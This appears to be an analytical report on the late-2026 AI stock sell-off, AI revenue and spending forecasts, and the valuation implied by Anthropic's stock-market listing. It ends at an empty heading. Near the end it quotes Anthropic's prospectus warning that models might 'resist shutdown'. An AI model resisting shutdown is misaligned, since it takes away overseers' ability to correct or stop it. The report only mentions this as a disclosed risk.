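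Higher interest rates reduce the value today of almost every company's future profits. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) attributes the fall on 19 November to higher rates, which is consistent with all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 falling that day. Rates explain the rest of the sell-off less well. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.34% on 5 October, when the Nasdaq was setting records (Asianet Newsable, *Nasdaq Continues To Hit Record Highs As Tech Stocks Gain*, 2026), but only 4.84% at the end of 5 November, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.5% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Shares in the homebuilder Lennar rose on 20 November, although homebuilders tend to suffer when borrowing gets more expensive. On 4 December, AI shares fell even though traders cut the number of rate rises they expected in 2027 from three to two.

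Investors worried about the heavy borrowing behind AI investment, and shares in some of the companies that rent out computing capacity fell furthest. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reports that by the morning of 20 November Nebius and Iren had each lost more than 35% since the end of October, while the chip maker Broadcom was still up 6% for the month. Higher interest rates would make borrowing for new data centres more expensive, and the Federal Reserve could raise rates if AI construction pushes up inflation. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that the construction was already adding to inflation, and Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed warned that it could help overheat the economy.

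**The elections.** On 5 November the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025, which Stanciuc links to the votes against data centres in the midterm elections. Companies that limits on data centres would hurt fell sharply, with AMD losing 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. The timing fits this explanation less well, because the Dow Jones index had risen 3% the day before, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. Either investors took a day to work out what the votes meant for data centres or something else contributed.

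Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The jump in Nvidia's shares on his return suggests how much his absence had cost. A holding worth $100 on 6 October was worth $52.50 on 20 November, by Bomey's figures, and $69 after the jump, so his return recovered at most about a third of the loss. Much of the fall had happened before he left. By 5 November, Nvidia had fallen from a record value of about $5.7 trillion, reached five weeks earlier, and was down 2.6% for the year.

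The day after the jump, with Nvidia's shares down 8.4%, Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth pointed out that Huang's return did nothing about oil prices, inflation or the Federal Reserve (Khaleej Times, *Nasdaq, S&P 500 fall as Nvidia-driven AI rally unwinds*, 2026).

More than one of these causes could have been at work, and daily prices can't separate them. Investors' comments were more consistent. On 20 November Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, told CBS News (*Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout*, 2026) that the idea of AI companies spending "unlimited amounts of money" to support the stock market was ending. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had beaten forecasts three days earlier, but stocks kept falling. Good sales at a chip maker were no longer enough to reassure investors, because they also reflect how much its customers are spending.

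Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, said on 16 November that Fed staff were modelling three ways AI could affect the economy: a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that drags down share prices. Citrini had feared rising unemployment, while investors in November feared a disappointing payoff, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) reports.

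### Early December

Shares partly recovered in the final week of November, when the S&P 500 gained 5.7%, but the index still finished the month down 3.1%, according to ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*. AI shares fell again on 4 December after the report that OpenAI's revenue was below its target.

That report revived a question from 2025 because, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026), it attributed the stalled sales largely to a lacklustre debut for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell said investors had feared exactly this kind of shortfall, in which enormous spending is out of line with the returns it can currently generate.

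At the close that day, the S&P 500 was about 7% below its October record and the Nasdaq about 12% below. The chip index was still up 32% for 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), but roughly 36% below its June peak. Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting firm RSM US, thought the AI bubble was deflating rather than bursting, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*.

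### Did advances in AI move stocks?

The sell-off coincided with some of AI's most impressive results. OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems on 6 October, the day the Nasdaq hit its record, and nobody quoted in that day's market report mentioned them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a new high on the Epoch index. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, as Understanding AI reports.

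The Riemann proof is close to an ideal test of how investors respond to AI progress, because it surprised forecasters, who had expected one in 2035, and the news came just after the stock market closed for the weekend. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, noted that Anthropic's price barely moved in after-hours trading. On Monday 23 November, the first full session after the announcement, the Nasdaq rose 6.5%, while Anthropic's shares ended at about $88, close to Friday's price. CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* attributes the day's gains to Nvidia.

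Marcus thinks investors were right to ignore the proof. Alpöge had guided Claude over several months, and they relied on the proof-checking language Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for it. Business and biology have nothing comparable. Sebastien Krier of Google DeepMind made the narrower point that solving an old problem in pure mathematics does not immediately widen Anthropic's profit margins.

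Krier's point explains the flat price even if Marcus is wrong about what AI can do. Investors could have been astonished by the proof and still expected Anthropic to earn the same amount next year. The flat price would also fit if they underestimated the proof, which will be the case if the skills it demonstrated turn out to speed up AI research.

Advances did move prices when investors could see whose profits or property were at risk. February's legal tools threatened particular companies. On 3 December, the US National Security Agency and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft cited recent AI breakthroughs in urging a faster move to stronger encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption to protect its owners' holdings, fell 12% that day.

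allAfrica's *Bitcoin Slides Toward $50,000 As Encryption Fears Drive Investors* (2026) reports that shares in the cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each rose about 14%. Nobody had shown that bitcoin's encryption was broken, and few details of the discoveries were public. Investors were reacting mostly to an official warning about a danger to something they owned.

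## Have AI revenues and spending matched forecasts?

AI companies have mostly earned and spent more than forecasters expected. Analysts' forecasts of data-centre spending were too low in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic's sales far exceeded its own targets. Most of the overly optimistic forecasts were OpenAI's, about its costs, users and sales late in 2026. There is much less evidence that customers are profiting from AI than that they are buying it.

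### Forecasts and outcomes

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the money going into AI data centres. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that, at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies would grow by about 20% that year. The totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* imply growth of 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. In December 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion. Vanguard now gives $777 billion, which must include an estimate for the last weeks of the year.

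In early 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion that year and $29.4 billion in 2026, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI expects to earn $12.7 billion in revenue this year*. Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion. Its 2026 total is still an estimate. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter, which was 18% above the first, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. That implies about $22 billion for the first nine months. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the $50 billion annual rate OpenAI reported for the end of November, the 2026 total will be about $35 billion.

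In autumn 2025, Anthropic was aiming for $20 billion to $26 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, according to *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year.

| Forecast | When made | Forecast figure | Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' capital expenditure, 2024 | Start of 2024 | +20% | +56% | 30% above |
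| Cloud companies' capital expenditure, 2025 | Start of 2025 | +20% | +73% | 44% above |
| Cloud companies' capital expenditure, 2026 | December 2025 | $527bn | $777bn | 47% above |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to October 2026 | Before the results | $109bn | $115.8bn | 6% above |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | Early 2025 | $12.7bn | $13.1bn | 3% above |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2026 | Early 2025 | $29.4bn | About $35bn | 18% above |
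| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2026 | Internal outlook for the quarter | About $62bn | $50bn | Nearly 20% below |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | Late 2025 | $4.2bn | $4.59bn | 9% above |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, 2026 | Autumn 2025 | $20–26bn | $65bn in July | 2.5 to 3.3 times as high |

The 2026 figure for capital expenditure is the least certain of the three, because it compares two firms' totals and companies differ on whether to count long leases as spending. Published totals for 2025 range from $381 billion to nearly $500 billion. But the consensus that Goldman Sachs tracks rose by nearly a quarter in the first weeks of 2026, so differences in counting can't explain most of the gap.

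Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, almost as much as the $70 billion Anthropic had hoped to earn in 2028. Its quarterly growth has slowed, though, from more than 140% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

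### Why consensus forecasts lag

The forecast for Nvidia was much more accurate than the forecasts for the cloud companies because it covered only the next quarter, and Nvidia publishes its own estimate for that quarter. Companies say much less about later years. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) notes that none of the five big spenders had published a formal forecast for 2027 by June 2026.

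Analysts therefore revise their estimates in jumps, after each round of quarterly results. The consensus for 2026 spending rose from $465 billion to $527 billion after the results of autumn 2025. During the next round it rose by $127 billion, to $667 billion, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. Estimates from August 2025, reported by Morningstar, were that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would together spend about $50 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. By June 2026 they were on course to spend about $330 billion more.

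Analysts also tend to assume that fast growth will fade. Spending was growing by 75% a year in the third quarter of 2025, and analysts expected the rate to drop to 49% in the next quarter and 25% by the end of 2026. For most companies this is a sensible assumption. But if spending keeps growing by 70% a year and analysts forecast 20% every January, the outcome will be

1.7 ÷ 1.2 − 1 ≈ 42%

above the forecast each time, which is close to the errors for 2025 and 2026.

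Analysts whose forecasts were repeatedly too low may still have reasoned well, if they were allowing for a crash. Suppose that each year they saw an 80% chance that spending would grow by 70% and a 20% chance that it would fall by 30%. A forecast of the average, 50% growth, would be too low in every year until the crash came.

A trend line has predicted spending more accurately so far. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that capital expenditure at the five companies has quadrupled since March 2023, growing by about 70% a year. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that they would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That quarter was easy to predict because the companies had already described their plans for the year. Epoch AI projected $770 billion for the whole of 2026,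 when the consensus was still around $667 billion.

Analyst consensus and the spending trend now disagree much more sharply. Vanguard's consensus figures show spending reaching $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If the trend continued, spending would be about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.2 trillion in 2028. Analysts have already raised their 2027 forecasts a lot. Their estimate for Alphabet alone climbed from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*.

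### Why shares can fall after good results

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue about 6% above analysts' consensus forecast and predicted revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, also more than analysts expected. Its shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*, but fell heavily later that week.

When a company beats the consensus every quarter, investors come to expect it, so a 6% beat may be no more than they had already priced in.

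One quarter's profit is also a very small part of what a share is worth. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit, so the extra $6.8 billion of sales brought in about $3.8 billion, roughly a tenth of one per cent of the company's market value of around $3.6 trillion on 19 November. Almost all the rest of that value depends on later years, and investors seem to have doubted those. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia would earn $261 billion a year, so the shares cost about 14 times annual profit. An investor who discounted future money at 7.3% a year would pay that much for profits that never grew, and Nvidia's revenue had just doubled. The low price probably also reflected, in part, the recent loss of its chief executive.

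AI spending raises suppliers' sales but is a cost to the companies that buy from them. Meta's shares fell 11% in October 2025 after it said it would spend up to $72 billion that year, according to Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter*. Goldman Sachs found that investors were rewarding companies that could clearly link their spending to revenue, such as some of the biggest cloud providers, and selling shares in those that borrowed to build while their profits were under pressure. Between June and December 2025, the average correlation between the largest spenders' share prices fell from 80% to 20%.

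### OpenAI's sales targets

OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets early in 2026 as Anthropic gained ground in coding and business software, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It had also failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. In October, after a strong quarter, it projected annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers (2026). Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

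OpenAI will probably beat the 2026 forecast it made in early 2025 but miss the targets it set during 2026. In November, investors were judging it by the later targets.

Part of the disappointment came from a measurement error. In September many investors believed that OpenAI's annualised revenue had already reached $70 billion. They had added the 70% growth the company reported to a guess of $40 billion for August, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). A person familiar with the matter instead told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports. On either account, the error arose from attempts to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts revenue differently. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle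 and CoreWeave fell when the lower figure came out, although OpenAI's sales had not changed.

### Costs and losses

OpenAI was far less accurate about costs than about revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* lists the company's internal projections of how much cash it would use up from 2025 to 2029. The projected total was about $34 billion in early 2025, $116 billion that autumn and $226 billion in early 2026. OpenAI also raised its revenue forecasts, by about 27% in the last revision.

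The cost of running OpenAI's models quadrupled in 2025, partly because more people used them than the company expected and it had to buy extra computing at short notice and higher prices. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 33%, against a target of 46%. By its own adjusted measure, it lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

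Anthropic has come closer to covering its costs. In late 2025 it expected to make its first profit in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of the year is a poor measure of how the business performed, because most of it came from accounting rules that count convertible notes as a larger liability when the company becomes more valuable.

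Anthropic's commitments are a better guide to the risk it has taken on. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all on computing. That equals 13 years of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Both companies' sales must keep growing quickly for them to pay for what they have ordered.

### How much growth the spending implies

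Wachter and Wachter used the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate how much economic growth these companies must expect. They assumed that the companies invest only what they expect to earn back, and calculated how much more productive AI would have to be for the spending to break even.

In 2022, before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced equipment that lasts four years, they owned 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter put their spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by m, the companies replace a quarter of the old equipment in the first year and expand the stock to m times its former size. They then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

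620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m] = 2,452

This gives m ≈ 2.7. The AI sector produced about 3% of US output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. That is still far more than the 0.7% productivity gain over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 from the tasks that AI can do.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size. They give each of two years a 50% chance of one, which produces three scenarios:

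| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty. The spending figures alone therefore support only the 5%, and the larger numbers depend on the choice of 50%. The estimate for 2027, which makes up 44% of the four-year total, is also uncertain. But if the companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the same formula would give m ≈ 2.4, so the main result doesn't depend heavily on that estimate.

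A more serious objection is that managers may be wrong, as when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed. Companies in a race may also each invest as if they will win most of the market, though they can't all do so. Wachter and Wachter tested this second possibility by treating each company as the only survivor. The implied productivity gain then ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Even a company sure of winning would therefore need AI to have become at least twice as productive, and the test can't show whether it has.

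### What customers have gained

If AI were already that productive, the companies using it should be benefiting. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than in its previous survey. The question allows only yes or no, so the result wouldn't reflect larger gains at companies that had already answered yes. The result does suggest that gains haven't been spreading to more companies, even as AI developers' sales multiplied.

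Anthropic's filing contains the best evidence on the other side. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Businesses seldom increase their spending that much on a product they find useless. But they can do so well before they know whether the product is worth the money, and they can later cut their spending. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest clients have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

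In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effect of the stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Building data centres added much less to GDP than the 2.4% of GDP spent on capital expenditure because most of the money goes on imports. If a $10 billion data centre contains $6 billion of foreign chips, only the other $4 billion adds to American output. Fortune (2026) reports a similar estimate, that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

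These estimates mostly measure the effect of building data centres, whereas Wachter and Wachter's 5% is the gain companies would need from using them. Both can be right if the gains arrive later in the decade, but the spending has come first and has to be financed until then.

### Paying for the wait

In January 2026 Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs estimated that the big technology companies would need profits of more than $1 trillion a year to keep earning the returns their investors were used to, according to Fortune (2026). The consensus forecast for their 2026 profits was $450 billion. Snider assumed that they would spend an average of $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. Based on Vanguard's figures, that average is now about $764 billion. If the required profit grows in proportion, it would be around $1.5 trillion a year.

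The five companies remain very profitable. They spread the cost of a data centre over its life when they calculate profit, but they pay the builders and chip makers straight away. Epoch AI found that their cash from operations was growing by about 23% a year and their cash spending on equipment by about 70%, so the two would be equal around the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's spending would not catch up with its operating cash until 2028, and Oracle's had already overtaken it.

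The investment manager Westwood expected the largest cloud companies to issue about $150 billion of new debt in 2026 and judged that they could easily carry it. Oracle is in a weaker position. It arranged $50 billion of financing in February 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will spend $105 billion on data centres and equipment in its 2027 financial year, more than the $90 billion of revenue it forecasts.

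Smaller companies that rent out computing, such as CoreWeave, pay the most to borrow. The rise in CoreWeave's bond yield to almost 18% did not make its existing debt more expensive, but the company would pay much more on a new loan at that rate. A company that borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it over four years must pay about $289 million a year at 6% interest and $372 million at 18%, so the same chips would have to earn 29% more to cover the loan.

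Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71% in the year to October 2026, while its sales to smaller AI clouds and to industrial and other business customers grew by 195%, to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The faster-growing group includes the companies for which borrowing has become most expensive.

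## What did Anthropic's listing show about how investors value a frontier developer?

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, although it had just made an operating loss. On reasonable assumptions, its revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in five years to justify that valuation. Investors were also very unsure what such a company is worth. In just over two weeks of trading, the share price ranged from $73.85 to $128.27.

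Before the listing, anyone who wanted to invest in a leading American developer had to negotiate a private deal or buy shares in a larger company with other businesses. Alphabet owns Google's search engine as well as Google DeepMind, and SpaceX builds rockets as well as AI. In The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, the investment adviser Bill Gunderson criticizes Anthropic as "a one-trick pony". That narrow focus also makes its share price informative about how investors value a frontier developer, because Anthropic earns its money by selling access to its models.

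### From $380 billion to $2.3 trillion

The top of the price range Anthropic set on 10 November, $78 a share, valued the company at about $1 trillion, or about $1.4 trillion fully diluted, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. The fully diluted figure is 46% higher than the $965 billion valuation of May, and it is the right one to compare because the May valuation also counted nearly all the shares Anthropic had promised to staff. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) compares the May valuation with the $1 trillion figure instead, which makes the gain look like 6%.

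Even that overstates a May investor's gain, because Anthropic was also issuing new shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) calculates the price per share in each private round, adjusted for a later share split. By that measure, the share price rose 32% from May to the top of the range.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share | Fully diluted valuation | Market value |
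| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February | Private funding round | $25.91 | $380bn | – |
| 28 May | Private funding round | $58.90 | $965bn | – |
| Early October | Investors' estimates | – | Up to $2tn | – |
| Later in October | Estimates after a company briefing | – | $1.4–1.5tn | – |
| After 5 November | Estimates after the fall in AI shares | – | $1.2–1.3tn | – |
| 10 November | Price range | $70–78 | $1.26–1.4tn | $0.92–1.02tn |
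| 18 November | Offer price | $83 | $1.5tn | $1.1tn |
| 19 November | First close | $97.17 | $1.75tn | $1.3tn |
| 25 November | Lowest price | $73.85 | $1.35tn | $1tn |
| 4 December | Record close | $126.00 | $2.3tn | $1.7tn |

News reports rarely specified which valuation investors' estimates referred to. The fully diluted valuation fits better, because it puts the bottom of the price range within the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion that investors were discussing a few days earlier.

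Revenue growth explains the whole rise in Anthropic's valuation between May and the offer. In May Anthropic (2026) announced that its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, so investors were paying about 21 times revenue. By the end of October annualised revenue was about $81 billion, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*), and the offer price valued the company at about 19 times that.

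The two cuts in investors' estimates had different causes. The October cut came after Anthropic told prospective investors how much its revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO valuation*, the November cut followed a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 in one day. Voters' support for limits on data centres may eventually matter to Anthropic, but investors learned nothing new about its sales that day.

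These estimates are weaker evidence than trades. On 9 October, when investors were talking about a $2 trillion valuation, a marketplace for private shares indicated a price of $85.10 a share, which valued the company at roughly $1.45 trillion. The lower estimates in November came from people who were about to buy and would gain from a lower price, some of whom told reporters that $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion was realistic. Two weeks later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above its range.

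The price after the listing is also an imperfect measure of how investors value Anthropic. Anthropic and a few existing holders sold about 1.1 billion shares to the public, roughly 8% of those outstanding. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. When so few shares are available, a rush of buyers can push the price up sharply, and market value is that price multiplied by all the shares, including those nobody is selling. The price rose 71% from its low on 25 November to 4 December, a period in which Anthropic published no quarterly results. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) attributes the rally largely to speculation.

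### What the offer price assumes

A rough calculation shows how much profit would justify $1.5 trillion. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, and that in five years the company will be worth 20 times its annual profit. That profit must then be

$1.5 trillion × 1.1⁵ ÷ 20 ≈ $121 billion.

If Anthropic keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $483 billion. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the required growth is

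(483 ÷ 68)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 48% a year.

Starting from October's $81 billion instead, the required growth is 43% a year.

Other assumptions raise the requirement. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's riskier debt seemed to yield about 8.5%. Shareholders get paid only after lenders, so 10% may be too low a return for them. At 15%, Anthropic would need a profit of $151 billion and growth of 55% a year. Nvidia's shares cost about 14 times its annual profit on the day Anthropic began trading. If investors valued Anthropic at that multiple in five years and still wanted a 10% return, its revenue would have to grow by 59% a year.

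The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that even the $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The method used here is more generous, requiring only $311 billion in 2031.

Even 59% a year is far slower than Anthropic's recent growth. In October its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion, or 14%. At 14% a month it would pass $483 billion in about 14 months, so investors who paid $83 must have expected growth to slow a great deal, or thought failure quite likely.

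Investors can therefore justify the price without believing in transformative AI. Revenue of $483 billion is about 1.5% of current US output, and Nvidia already earns more than twice the profit in the calculation. The price is also consistent with a belief in transformative AI. For example, a 10% chance that Anthropic is worth $10 trillion today and a 90% chance that it is worth $556 billion average out to $1.5 trillion.

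### How much a delay would matter

If investors came to think that the same profit would arrive two years later, the company would lose

1 − 1 ÷ 1.1² ≈ 17%

of its value. A fall from $2 trillion to $1.25 trillion, roughly what happened to investors' estimates between early October and early November, would need a delay of about five years. That is a huge change in AI timelines for one month, and several prominent forecasters were shortening theirs that autumn.

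Smaller changes in other beliefs would have had the same effect. The table changes one assumption at a time. With the others unchanged, a valuation of $2 trillion requires revenue growth of 57% a year.

| Assumption | Value at $2tn | Value at $1.25tn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until Anthropic earns the profit | 5 | About 10 |
| Revenue growth per year | 57% | 43% |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 25% | 16% |
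| Company's value as a multiple of profit | 20 | 12.5 |
| Return investors want per year | 10% | 21% |
| Chance that the shares become worthless | 0% | 37.5% |

Slower growth is the most natural explanation for the October cut, because Anthropic's quarterly growth had just fallen by two-thirds. A lower multiple or a higher required return is a better explanation for the November cut, because investors marked down most AI companies at once.

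Short delays are almost impossible to detect in the share price. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. By the same arithmetic, a six-week delay should lower the company's value by about 1%. Investors were discussing the delay on 30 November, and the shares rose 15.9% that day as other AI shares also recovered.

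### Dilution, cash and the chance of failure

The calculation assumes that today's shareholders will receive all the profit in five years. The fully diluted valuation includes shares Anthropic has already promised, but the company will probably issue more to pay staff and raise money. If the number of shares grows by 3% a year, it will be 16% higher after five years, and the profit needed to justify the offer price will rise from $121 billion to $140 billion.

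The risk of failure matters more. With a 20% chance that the shares become worthless, Anthropic's profit must reach $151 billion if it succeeds.

Zvi reports that Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The company then received about $118 billion, before fees, from the listing and a private sale of shares (Anthropic, 2026). If all that money were spare, buyers at the offer price would have been paying only about $1.25 trillion for the business itself. But Anthropic has already promised to spend $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which is more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate.

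A delay would cost more than the 17% above, because Anthropic would owe most of the money for these bills whether or not customers arrived on time. If a two-year delay forced it to raise an extra $100 billion to cover them, its owners would lose roughly another 7% of the company's value.

### Growth and spending in the prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document companies must give investors before a listing, on 26 October. In it, Anthropic warned that its growth "may not be sustainable", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The company also suggested that its exceptional growth might reflect an early stage of adoption. Five customers supplied 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Greek site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. But the number of customers spending at least $100,000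 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, so the growth does not come only from a few large accounts.

The 25% profit margin in the calculation is far above what Anthropic has achieved. Its computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If that share stays at 55%, Anthropic can reach a 25% margin only if all its other costs are at most 20% of revenue. Its operating margin in the third quarter was −3%, but would have been about 8% without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations of shares to charity.

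Anthropic's computing commitments were still growing during the sale and reached $900.9 billion on 10 November, with some payments running until 2045. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Some agreements depend on suppliers delivering capacity, so the final bill could be lower. Others require Anthropic to pay even if it doesn't use the computing.

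Anthropic's largest near-term bill comes from SpaceX. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is $37 billion a year, or 55% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Pricing the risks of advanced AI

Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 main pages of its prospectus to risks and 48 to its business, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The company wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown". It also warned that using AI to speed up its own research could make models more capable faster than it could make them safe, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

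Zvi thinks Anthropic still played down the danger. He reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, shareholders are paying for the same process that Anthropic lists as a risk.

Investors who bought the shares may still have taken the prospectus's warnings seriously. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so readers expect alarming language. Investors who fear human extinction also have no reason to prefer other investments. Zvi notes that Anthropic's own shares and bonds would perform identically if humanity went extinct.

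Smaller dangers, such as a costly accident or a government order to stop training, should lower the price, and so should the chance that Anthropic gives up profit for safety. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board, so public shareholders could not overrule a decision to slow down. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Investors who agree with him have little reason to discount the shares for the risk that Anthropic slows down alone.

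### OpenAI and SpaceX

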